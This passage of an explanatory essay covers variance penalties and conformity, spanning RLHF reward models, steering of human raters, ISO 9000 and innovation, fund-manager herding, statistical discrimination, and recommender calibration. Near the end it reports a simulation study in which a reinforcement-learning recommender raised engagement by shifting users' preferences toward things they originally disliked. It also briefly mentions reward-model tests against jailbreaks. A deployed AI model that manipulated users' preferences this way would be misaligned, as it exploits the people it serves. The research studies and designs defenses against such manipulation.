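Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found no convergence. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and those students had an open ChatGPT account.

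The researchers averaged the cosine similarity between each essay and the others on the same question in the same group. This average was 0.788 without AI access. Access changed it by 0.003, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. For comparison, essays on the same topic but different questions had a similarity of 0.72.

Access to the AI raised the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated by 22 percentage points, so the lack of convergence wasn't because students avoided the AI's text. Contractor and Reyes suggest that the essays didn't converge because an open-ended question allows many valid answers, whereas people who use AI to generate ideas converge on common suggestions. But short stories are at least as open-ended, and Doshi and Hauser found that they did converge.

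Another possibility is that the essays had little room to converge. All students on a topic received the same introductory reading, and even the essays written without AI closely resembled it. Students also used ChatGPT more often to explain concepts (56% of those with access) than to draft text (29%), and about 30% didn't use AI at all. Someone who asks for an explanation and then writes the essay still does more of the work that makes it their own than someone who asks for a draft.

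A week later, the students wrote another essay without AI, and the groups again showed no difference in similarity. We can't tell from this whether convergence lasts, since there was none in the first session.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a lasting effect, with participants continuing to give AI-like answers after they stopped using ChatGPT. On the first day of the study, answers to one creative task were about equally similar in the ChatGPT group (0.35) and the control group (0.36). Answers in the ChatGPT group were more alike on each of the next four days, for example 0.45 against 0.30 on the fourth. Repeated use over several days could plausibly form a habit that one 35-minute session doesn't, but the two studies also used different tasks, so they can't establish how much exposure a lasting effect requires.

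Studies outside the laboratory cover more people but provide weaker evidence about causes. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that found style becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. This could have happened because people copied text from an AI, because their own writing habits changed, or because of changes in who was writing and what they wrote about.

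### Training on people who disagree

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human ratings, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

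RLHF can narrow a chatbot's style without an explicit penalty on disagreement. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training reduced stylistic variety. This may be partly because the reward model gives each answer the same score for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard reward models rank answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. The Borda count depends on how many raters prefer an answer, and much less on how much it matters to them.

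One example in the paper is a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. The assistant therefore learns to leave it out, which does serious harm to the few who need the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

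Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If an answer often beats strong alternatives but also often loses to weak ones, the model can explain this with a large σ. More data won't remove this spread if it comes from real disagreement.

The developer can then explicitly penalize disagreement by training the chatbot on a low point in each answer's range of scores instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below, which is about μ − 2.33σ for a bell curve. An answer with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 then gets −0.33. A less popular but less divisive answer, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, gets 0.53, so training favors it.

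Whether this penalty favors the majority depends on who would be badly served. The scores below are invented, and the share of comparisons won applies within each pair.

| Answer | Score from 80% of raters | Score from the other 20% | Comparisons won | Average score | Low-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 9 | 10 | 20% | 9.2 | 9 |
| Leaves it out | 10 | 0 | 80% | 8.0 | 0 |
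| Unusual style | 5 | 10 | 20% | 6.0 | 5 |
| Plain style | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A model trained the standard way would leave out the grant and use the plain style. A model trained on the low-end score would mention the grant, because omitting it is terrible for some users. It would still use the plain style, even though the unusual one has a higher average score. The penalty protects minorities from answers that fail them, but it also discourages answers that a minority loves and everyone else finds slightly worse. A developer would first have to learn these scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to determine even the average.

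They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was more harmless. They then checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of rating | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
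|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation, no penalty | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and standard deviation, low-end score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Flexible range of scores, no penalty | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Flexible range of scores, low-end score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range without using its low end made the models worse at rejecting harmful answers, so the penalty itself made the difference. The penalty was useful here because a jailbreak produces an answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. But the disagreement came mainly from different instructions, not from people with different tastes or values.

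The experiment didn't train a chatbot with the penalty or observe its users. A chatbot that avoided every divisive answer would give people a safer and probably blander default, and users who save effort would tend to accept it. This could make their writing more alike, but none of these experiments tested that. Scoring answers separately for each rater would remove disagreement between people from the penalty and leave only each rater's own inconsistency. Separate forecasts likewise remove differences between people from forecast error.

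### Getting raters to fit the model

A reward model also assumes a rule for how people choose based on what they value. If raters follow a different rule, the developer can change the model or try to change how raters answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach, which is a form of steering, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. One path picks up a coin but goes the wrong way, while the other heads straight for the goal but doesn't reach it. Under a rule called partial return, people prefer the path with more points so far, which is the one with the coin. Under a rule called regret, they prefer the path whose moves are closer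 to the best possible, which is the one toward the goal.

The researchers tried three interventions. They displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. In the question experiment, they asked a control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked other people which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage them to judge by partial return, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to judge by regret. They also tested whether the training carried over to a different game.

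| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Train people to use the rule | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The control group's answers also fit regret fairly well already, which left less room for improvement. In a further experiment, with random events in the game, the researchers reused the regret question and added one meant to move answers toward a third rule. That rule judges a path by its points and by where the vehicle ends up. Neither question significantly moved answers toward its intended rule,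 but the new one significantly moved them toward regret.

The changes usually, but not always, helped the algorithm learn a reward function that led to good play. Training people to use partial return made their answers fit that rule better, but the algorithm learned less from those answers than from the control group's.

Displaying the quantities requires the developer to already know what people value, so it works only as a demonstration. Training people and rewording the question are practical, and they show that a developer can reduce a model's error by changing what people say. None of the three causes of homogenization explains the shift. The algorithm didn't penalize disagreement or choose the interventions, and following the rules took people more effort.

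The study measured how well people's answers fit a rule, not how similar the answers were to each other. People who apply the same rule to the same point values without mistakes will give the same answers, so this kind of training could make raters more alike. But the researchers assigned the point values in this game. If raters hold different values, a shared rule could make each person's choices more predictable without removing the differences between people.

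The experiments don't show a lasting change in what anyone wants. The researchers aimed to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, and they didn't ask participants the ordinary question again weeks later. The partial-return training carried over to a new game, but within the same study. Professional raters who apply one rule every day for months might also apply it to judgments outside work, but researchers would have to follow them after the job ends to find out.

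## Firms, fund managers and job applicants under a penalty on variation

It made little difference to the raters in the delivery game which rule they followed. At work, someone who departs from a procedure, a benchmark or a familiar career path may lose a certificate, a job or part of a salary, and often knows it. This risk gives people their own reason to conform, even if nobody steers them. The optimizer here is usually an institution, such as a company or an employer, and it rarely writes its penalty down as a formula.

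### Process management and new ideas

By the 1990s, methods for reducing variation had spread from factories to other parts of companies. Six Sigma, which began at Motorola, uses statistics to cut defects to about three per million. ISO 9000, a family of international standards launched in 1987, requires a firm to document its processes and follow them, and an outside registrar certifies that it does.

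ISO 9000 discourages variation within a firm more than differences between firms. Two certified companies can use different procedures as long as each follows its own consistently.

Benner and Tushman (2003), in *Exploitation, exploration, and process management*, argue that such programs help organizations in stable conditions but conflict with innovation that is more than incremental. Their retrospective, *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* (2015), describes how this happens. A firm maps each process, removes steps that look wasteful and follows the ones that remain. Success in manufacturing then encourages managers to treat product development the same way. But work on an unfamiliar technology needs more variation, and its benefits are distant and hard to measure. Managers therefore tend to favor small improvements to existing products, which produce measurable results sooner.

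Benner and Tushman (2002) tested this on photography and paint companies from 1980 to 1999 in *Process management and technological innovation*. Photography was moving from chemical film to digital technology, while paint makers were mainly cutting costs and reducing solvents. The researchers counted each firm's ISO 9000 certifications. They measured exploration by how much a firm's patents drew on knowledge it had used in earlier patents, with those that drew on none rated the most exploratory.

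Knowledge at Wharton reports that in photography, more certifications were associated with a significant fall in the number of patents based entirely on knowledge new to the firm. The pattern in paint was similar but weaker. The decline in photography extended to moderately new ideas, as firms also produced fewer patents that drew up to nearly 40% of their content from familiar knowledge and shifted toward patents that drew 80% or more from it.

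This measure captures what is new to a firm and doesn't compare firms with each other. If a film maker and a lens maker each return to their own expertise, both become more predictable, but they may have less in common than before. Selection could also explain part of the result, since a firm may seek certification because it has already decided to concentrate on its existing products. Following firms over time helps to rule out lasting differences between them as an explanation, but not a change of strategy that coincides with certification.

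*Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009) studied new products instead of patents. Over a decade in the photography industry, firms with more ISO 9000 practices responded less to new generations of digital technology. The effect was stronger for established film companies than for firms that entered from other industries. The result supports the earlier finding, but it comes from the same industry and also relies on ISO 9000 to measure process management.

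Yiu, Lam and Yeung (2021), in *Process Institutionalization Crowds Out Innovativeness?*, found the opposite for research and development spending. Among the 266 manufacturers in the S&P 500 index of large US companies in 1987, they found 123 that later obtained ISO 9000 certification, and had enough data to analyze 114. Research and development spending as a share of sales rose after a firm's first certificate, though the result was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

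Both findings could be correct. For example, a film company that spends more on improving film raises its research budget but explores less. Yiu and colleagues also found that certified firms cut research more in recessions and when their industry's sales fluctuated, and raised it more when they had spare equipment. They interpret this as better control of risk. A penalty on uncertainty could produce the same cuts, since research is risky and becomes harder to assess in an unstable market.

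Patent counts have a similar limitation. In *Two Sides Of The Same Coin?*, Wayoro, Nonguierma and Parkouda (2024) studied 81 countries between 1993 and 2019 and found that more certificates under ISO 9001, part of the ISO 9000 family, were associated with more patent applications. All three worked for the Standards Council of Canada. Benner told Knowledge at Wharton that a company that applies process management to patenting may end up with more patents that are each less innovative. National totals also can't show that the certified firms filed the extra patents.

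Firms may accept the routine because it pays. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* found that manufacturers' financial performance improved after their first certification, compared with similar uncertified firms. Others may copy their competitors. The 2015 retrospective cites research in which early adopters customized quality programs to their needs, while later ones gave in to pressure to adopt a standardized version. Such imitation could make firms' procedures more alike, even though ISO 9000 lets each firm write its own.

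The manufacturer 3M is a well-known example. James McNerney brought Six Sigma there from General Electric in 2001, and his successor, George Buckley, later warned of the danger "when you value sameness more than you value creativity". Benner and Tushman quote Buckley but make no causal claim, because many other things affect how much a company invents.

### Why a penalty on tracking error rewards copying the benchmark

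Investors often judge a fund against a benchmark, such as an index of large companies. Tracking error is how much the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's varies, usually measured as the standard deviation of that difference.

That difference depends only on where the fund's holdings depart from the benchmark's:

fund return − benchmark return = Σ (fund's share in asset i − benchmark's share in asset i) × return on asset i

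A fund that holds the same assets in the same proportions as its benchmark always matches the benchmark's return, so it has no tracking error even if the market halves. A fund that holds only cash earns a steady return but has a large tracking error, because the benchmark's return fluctuates.

Suppose a benchmark is half technology shares and half other shares. One manager expects technology to beat the rest by 2 percentage points a year, and another expects it to trail by 2. The gap between the two halves has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a manager moves a share d of the fund into the favored half, the expected gain over the benchmark is 2d and the tracking error is 15d. With a penalty on the square of the tracking error, the score is

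2d − λ(15d)²

which is highest at d = 1/(225λ), as long as the fund has that much left to move.

| λ | First manager's share in technology | Second manager's share in technology | Each manager's expected gain (points a year) | Tracking error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 7.5 |
| 0.02 | 72% | 28% | 0.44 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 46% | 0.09 | 0.7 |

The managers still disagree as much as before, but at λ = 0.1 their funds are nearly identical. The benchmark makes funds more alike only if they share it, as with the clinic's 20-minute target. Spreading money across several such funds doesn't protect an investor, because funds with the same holdings fall together.

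Critics use the term closet indexing for funds that charge for active management but hold nearly the same shares as the index. A fund that puts 80% of its money into the index and picks shares with the other 20% has to beat the index by 6.5 percentage points on that 20% to recover a 1.3% fee.

### How fund managers lose their jobs

A fund manager can face pressure to stay close to other funds even without a formal penalty on tracking error. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers who each ran a US growth or growth and income fund alone. The researchers had no data on the managers' contracts, so they looked at which managers lost their positions.

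They counted a manager as terminated if the manager left the fund and then either disappeared from the industry's records or managed less money than before. This happened in 15.5% of the 1,320 manager-years between 1992 and 1994. Some of these managers may have left voluntarily.

Performance mattered more for younger fund managers. For a manager of the average age, 44, a market-risk-adjusted return 10 percentage points below average raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points. For a manager ten years younger, it raised the chance by 14 points.

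For managers under 45, trailing the market also raised the chance of termination much more than beating it lowered the chance. Each point below the market raised the chance by 1.72 percentage points, while each point above lowered it by only 0.32. Suppose a young manager takes a bet that is equally likely to leave the fund 5 points above or below the market. A loss raises the chance of termination by 8.6 percentage points and a win lowers it by 1.6, so the bet raises it by 3.5 on average. Dismissals therefore act as a penalty on variance, even though the fund company hasn't written one. Among managers aged 45 or older, the effects of trailing and beating the market did not differ significantly in size.

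Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether unusual choices were dangerous in themselves. They measured how far each fund's mix of ten industry sectors and its unsystematic risk were from the average for its type of fund. Unsystematic risk is the part of a fund's variability that movements of the whole market don't explain. It is close to tracking error when the benchmark is the market and the fund moves one for one with it.

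The table shows how much a manager's chance of termination changes, in percentage points, when the manager is one standard deviation more unusual. The estimates hold performance constant.

| Manager and type of deviation | Fund trails the market | Fund beats the market |
|---|---|---|
| Age 35, unusual sectors | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| Age 35, unusual level of risk | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Age 45, unusual sectors | +2.7 | +0.4 |
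| Age 45, unusual level of risk | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Of these figures, only 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 are statistically significant, so the evidence that companies punish unusual managers is much stronger for those who lose than for those who win. A famous manager could still get into trouble after a good year. Jeff Vinik's Magellan fund at Fidelity beat 80% of growth funds in 1995, when he concentrated it in technology shares. He left in 1996 after the press criticized that concentration and his later move into cash and bonds.

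Chevalier and Ellison point out that the two pressures sometimes conflict. A young manager who fears a loss has a reason to copy the whole market, which would remove unsystematic risk. But the average fund had about 4.7 points of unsystematic risk, so a manager who copied the market would stand out from other managers.

### Do young managers conform?

Younger managers did hold more conventional portfolios. A manager ten years younger than average had a sector mix about 11% closer to that of similar funds, and unsystematic risk about 12% closer. A manager ten years older than average took about 7% more unsystematic risk. These comparisons control for fund size, fund type and year. Together with age, these factors explained only 8% to 18% of the variation in managers' choices, which left a good deal of individuality.

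This is some of the clearest evidence that people conform when deviation is penalized, because the same study measures both the penalty and the behavior. But it compares different people of different ages. Fund companies may give cautious young managers the conventional funds, or older managers may have learned where their own judgment is reliable. Dismissals are a less convincing explanation. If companies mostly dismissed unconventional managers, the older managers who remained should be more conventional than the younger ones, but they were less so.

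Economists have proposed several reasons for herding that don't require an employer to dislike variation. In a model by Scharfstein and Stein, which Chevalier and Ellison summarize, skilled managers receive similar information while unskilled ones receive noise. Disagreeing with others therefore makes a manager look unskilled, so managers may ignore good information to fit in. In a model by Zwiebel, average managers choose the conventional option because it lowers their risk of dismissal. Prendergast and Stole predict that young managers will instead act boldly to signal confidence in what they know, but the fund data fit this prediction less well.

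Professional forecasters behave similarly. Chevalier and Ellison cite a study by Lamont in which economic forecasters moved further from the consensus as they aged. Lamont compared forecasters with their younger selves, so differences between generations are a less likely explanation. Chevalier and Ellison also cite Hong, Kubik and Solomon, who found that younger stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus and tended to publish after older analysts. Publishing later lets young analysts read the others' forecasts first and possibly imitate them. Some of that imitation may be sensible, because other people's forecasts contain information.

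In a more recent paper, *Performance Isn't Everything* (2014, revised 2020), Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche found that fund managers' careers still depended largely on past returns and on how much money investors added or withdrew. This supports the link between results and jobs, but it doesn't establish that managers hold conventional portfolios because of it. They also found that women were less likely to be promoted than men with comparable records.

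### Job applicants who are harder to assess

Employers judge applicants before seeing them work. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, asked whether uncertainty about workers' productivity could by itself lower one group's pay when two groups, such as Black and white workers or women and men, are equally productive.

In their model, an employer sees a test score, y, which equals true productivity, q, plus a random error, u. If productivity and errors both follow normal distributions, the employer's best estimate combines the score with the group's average productivity, α, just as the writing assistant combined a user's message with the average taste:

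E(q | y) = (1 − γ)α + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

The weight γ is the test's reliability. The remaining uncertainty is Var(q)(1 − γ). A risk-averse employer loses more from a bad surprise than it gains from an equally large good one. For one standard way to describe this, a − b·e^(−cq), Aigner and Cain show that the employer should choose applicants by

E(q | y) − k × Var(q | y), where k = c/2

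This is the usual average minus a variance penalty. The variance here is the employer's uncertainty about an applicant, which can be large even if the applicant's work would be perfectly consistent.

Suppose two groups both have an average productivity of 100 and a variance of 100. The test has an error variance of 25 for the first group and 100 for the second, so its reliability is 0.8 and 0.5. Once the employer sees an applicant's score, the remaining variance in productivity is 20 for the first group and 50 for the second. At k = 0.1, the employer subtracts 2 points from every applicant in the first group and 5 from every applicant in the second.

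| Test score | Easier to assess: estimate | Easier to assess: after penalty | Harder to assess: estimate | Harder to assess: after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 82 | 90 | 85 |
| 90 | 92 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 95 |
| 120 | 116 | 114 | 110 | 105 |

Two applicants who would both produce 120 and both score 120 are worth 114 and 105 to this employer. Six points of the 9-point gap arise because one applicant's test is less reliable, so the employer relies more on the group average. This effect cancels out across the whole group, because it helps people with low scores as much as it hurts people with high ones. The penalty adds the other 3 points, and it does so at every score.

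Hiring thresholds can also disadvantage the second group without any variance penalty. If the employer hires only people whose estimate is at least 110, applicants in the first group need a score of 112.5 and those in the second need 120. About 13% of the first group would qualify, compared with 8% of the second, although the groups are equally able. Aigner and Cain describe this mechanism too, and think it fits college admissions better than most jobs. They cite evidence that the SAT, an American college admission test, predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

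They doubted that the variance penalty explained much of the pay gap. Black workers earned perhaps 10% to 30% less than white workers with the same schooling, a gap they considered too large for risk aversion to explain. A large firm can spread the risk over many hires. If it employs 100 people from the second group and its errors in assessing them are unrelated, the variance of their average output is 0.5, compared with 50 for a single worker. Employers who mind risk less would also compete for undervalued workers, and a large penalty would make it profitable to develop better tests. They also knew of no data in which the harder-to-assess group earned more at low scores, as the table predicts.

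### Would applicants change themselves?

Aigner and Cain take workers' skills and education as given when the workers reach the job market, so they don't show that applicants change in response to the penalty.

The model does imply that an applicant gains by becoming easier to assess. If the second applicant takes another equally unreliable test with an unrelated error and again scores 120, the remaining uncertainty falls from 50 to 33.3, and the applicant's value to the employer rises from 105 to 110. Taking another test doesn't require the applicant to become more like anyone else.

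An applicant might choose a degree or career path that employers already know how to judge. If many applicants did this, their records would become more alike. Planning to work more consistently wouldn't help, since the employer can't observe this before hiring.

Michael Spence's model of job market signaling, which Aigner and Cain discuss, does let applicants respond. They can acquire a signal such as schooling, which is easier for productive people to get. Employers pay more to workers who have the signal, so productive workers acquire it, which confirms the employers' expectations. Two equally able groups could end up needing different amounts of schooling for the same wage. Aigner and Cain doubt that this would last, because a productive worker facing the higher requirement could offer to start at a lower wage in exchange for being hired with less schooling.

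In Spence's model, people invest in education because it distinguishes them from less productive workers. They would do this even if employers didn't mind uncertainty, so a rise in standard qualifications wouldn't by itself show that applicants were responding to a variance penalty. A better test would compare applicants' choices before and after an employer became less averse to risk, for example because it began offering trial periods that made a bad hire cheaper. If the penalty had been driving people toward familiar qualifications, more of them should then choose unusual ones.

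## Changes to objectives that reduce the pressure to conform

A variance penalty pressures people to conform only when it covers variation that comes from them, the system can influence them, and influencing them is easier than adapting to them. A designer can weaken the pressure by changing any of these conditions, though each change has a drawback.

### Personal targets and tolerance bands

In the clinic that scored doctors on appointment length, personal targets removed the reward for making doctors alike but kept the reward for routine.

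A tolerance band can weaken both. Suppose appointments between 15 and 25 minutes cost nothing, and any other appointment costs the squared distance to the nearest edge of the band. As before, half the doctors average 17 minutes and half average 23, with a standard deviation of 2. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, the expected losses are:

| | Shared 20-minute target | Band from 15 to 25 minutes |
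|---|---|---|
| Doctors as they are | 13 | 0.30 |
| Each doctor's standard deviation halved | 10 | 0.01 |
| Every doctor averages 20 minutes | 4 | 0.01 |

With the band, the clinic gains about 0.3 from either change, so even a small cost of changing the doctors would outweigh the benefit.

People outside the band still face pressure to conform. A doctor who averages 28 minutes has an expected loss of about 13, down from 68 with the shared target, and can reduce it by moving toward the edge of the band. The width of the band should therefore depend on what patients need. If the clinic based it on how most doctors already work, it would penalize doctors just for working differently.

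The cost is that the score ignores everything inside the band, which was Taguchi's reason for replacing pass/fail limits.

### Penalizing the variance of a whole list

A variance penalty can favor variety if it applies to a list instead of to each item separately. Wang and Zhu (2009), in *Portfolio Theory of Information Retrieval*, adapted Markowitz's portfolio theory to search results. They score a list by

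score = E[R] − b·Var(R)

where R is the average relevance of the documents, weighted by their position, and b is the price of variance. If document i has weight wᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between documents i and j, then

Var(R) = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼρᵢⱼ

with the second sum over all pairs. As with the variance of the total, the second part grows when items succeed or fail together.

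Suppose someone searches for "mercury", and the search engine estimates a 60% chance that they mean the planet and a 40% chance that they mean the metal. A page is worth 1 if it matches the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. The engine shows two pages with equal weight.

| List | Expected relevance | Variance | Score at b = 0 | Score at b = 0.5 | Score at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages about the planet | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
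| One page about each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two planet pages are either both relevant or both irrelevant. A mixed list, with one page about each meaning, always has exactly one relevant page, so its variance is zero. It scores higher than the two planet pages once b exceeds about 0.42.

A penalty on each page's own variance wouldn't produce this result, because every page here has a variance of 0.24. The uncertainty penalty in the Kuaishou simulations applied to each video separately, so it didn't reward combining videos whose errors offset each other, and DORL needed a separate entropy term to encourage variety.

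Wang and Zhu tested their method on standard search collections, in which assessors had judged which documents were relevant. They compared it with ranking by expected relevance alone, using three ways of estimating relevance. Their method did better on 175 of 180 measurements, and 97 of the improvements were statistically significant.

The researchers tuned b for each measure and sometimes made it negative, which favors similar documents, so not all of those gains came from variety. Positive values worked best for finding at least one or two relevant documents in the top ten, and negative values for finding many. In a test where documents had to cover different aspects of a topic, the best b was between 4 and 12 for lists of up to 15 documents, but near zero for lists of more than 20.

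Variety within a list also doesn't keep people different from each other, since everyone who searches for "mercury" may get the same two pages.

### Matching each person's own mix of interests

Calibrated recommendation aims to match the mix of genres in each user's list to the mix that user has watched. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A system that knows only this history would guess the genre of the next film correctly 70% of the time by always guessing romance, but only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) by guessing each genre as often as the user watches it. A system that maximizes accuracy can therefore recommend ten romances and no action films.

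Steck instead chooses the list that maximizes

(1 − λ)·(predicted relevance) − λ·Σ p(g)·log[p(g)/q(g)]

where p(g) is genre g's share of what the user has watched and q(g) is its share of the list. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the shares match. To keep it finite when a genre is missing, Steck mixes 1% of p into q. For this user, a list of seven romances and three action films has a penalty of 0. Eight and two have a penalty of about 0.03, and ten and none about 1.13, so the largest penalty is for leaving an interest out.

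If one user watches 70% romance and another watches 30%, calibration keeps those proportions in their recommendations. A shared diversity target that gave both users an even split would make the first user's list more varied than an all-romance one, but it would also make the two users' lists more alike.

Steck tested this on film ratings from about 140,000 MovieLens users by hiding some of the films each person had watched and counting how many appeared in the lists.

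| λ | Hidden films found in the top 10 | Mismatch with the user's genres, top 10 | Hidden films found in the top 50 | Mismatch, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 0.677 | 46.4% | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 0.274 | 46.4% | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 14.6% | 0.084 | 46.0% | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.054 | 41.7% | 0.009 |

Moderate calibration removed more than half of the mismatch in the top ten and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Near-perfect calibration lowered accuracy by more than half.

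Calibration can also confine people to their past interests, making recommendations less varied for someone who has watched only one genre. Steck proposes mixing a common distribution, such as an equal share for every genre, into each person's target. But this also makes the targets more alike. If the common distribution has a weight of 10%, every difference between two people's targets shrinks by 10%.

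In their survey *Calibrated Recommendations*, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers and found that 88% tested calibration offline, on stored data, while only one reported a field test. In that test, matching recommendations to users' past taste for popular or obscure items promoted less popular items without reducing the click-through rate. In one of the user studies they reviewed, with 500 participants, calibration led people to choose less popular, lower-budget films, and they didn't rate the recommendations as worse.

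Targets based on the past also go out of date, as with the doctor who settled at 19 minutes after learning a new examination. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test at Spotify that replaced each listener's 90-day average mix of music and podcasts with a target that depends on factors such as time of day and device. The share of podcast recommendations that led to a stream rose by 36.6%, and total listening time rose by 1.28%.

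Both groups in the Spotify test received calibrated recommendations, so the test didn't compare calibration with no calibration. It also didn't measure whether listeners became more alike. The new system chooses the target most likely to get a stream, which makes it more responsive than a fixed average. But the target no longer describes only what the listener likes, so it gives the listener less protection from steering.

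### Penalizing changes in preferences

A designer can also leave the rest of the objective alone and penalize the system for changing people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Stuart Russell, who made the claim about click-maximizing systems, co-wrote the paper.

In the simulation, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. The better an item matches that direction, the more the user values it. At each step the recommender shows a selection of items, and the user picks one, usually one they value highly.

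Preferences then change according to a model from economics. Users form expectations about what they will see, and they drift toward preferences that this content would satisfy. They also give weight to what they like now, so their preferences change gradually. For example, someone whose feed is mostly sport may come to like sport because liking it makes the feed more enjoyable.

In the experiment, all users start with preferences near 130 degrees. They choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement from them there. This design assumes Russell's premise that predictable users are easier to serve, so the experiment tests a remedy, not whether the problem exists on real platforms.

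A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 records of what users saw and chose. The network can then simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

One approach penalizes a recommender for moving users' preferences away from two "safe shifts" that are considered relatively trustworthy and form a trust region. This avoids having to define which changes are bad. The first safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. The second is the change that would happen under a recommender that shows random items, which stands in for having no recommender.

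To measure the distance from a safe shift, they take the items the user chose and compare what these are worth under the user's current preferences and under the safe ones. A large gap means the system has led the user to like things they otherwise wouldn't. The full objective adds three values with equal weight:

score = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

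Suppose an item is worth 8 to a user now, but −2 under their initial preferences and −1 under the preferences they would have developed naturally. These values add up to a score of 5. An item worth 4, 4 and 3 scores 11, so the system ranks it higher even though the user currently likes it less.

Carroll and colleagues compared reinforcement learning agents that plan over the whole interaction with recommenders that maximize immediate engagement. In the results below, the agents were trained directly on simulated users.

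| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term agent got the most engagement by moving users to a single region of the circle, where they chose things they would originally have slightly disliked. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to where they started and to where they would have gone naturally. The paper calls the loss in engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a platform that depends on advertising might not accept.

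The penalty also worked when the agent trained on the neural network's simulated users instead of the "real" ones, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without the penalty. But the network underestimated the harm. It predicted a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalized agent, more than twice the true figure. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a platform could use such estimates to compare designs but shouldn't rely on the exact values.

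Since all users began with similar preferences, the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would stop different people from converging. A penalty on leaving one's initial preferences can also create a new pressure toward routine. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that minimized only the distance from initial preferences would act to keep people from changing at all. The random recommender partly solves this by allowing some change, but the objective would still penalize a system for introducing someone to a lasting new interest.

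### Who decides which changes are acceptable

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers chose which shifts counted as safe and gave all three values equal weight. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways to decide whose judgment should count when a person's preferences change, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
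|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
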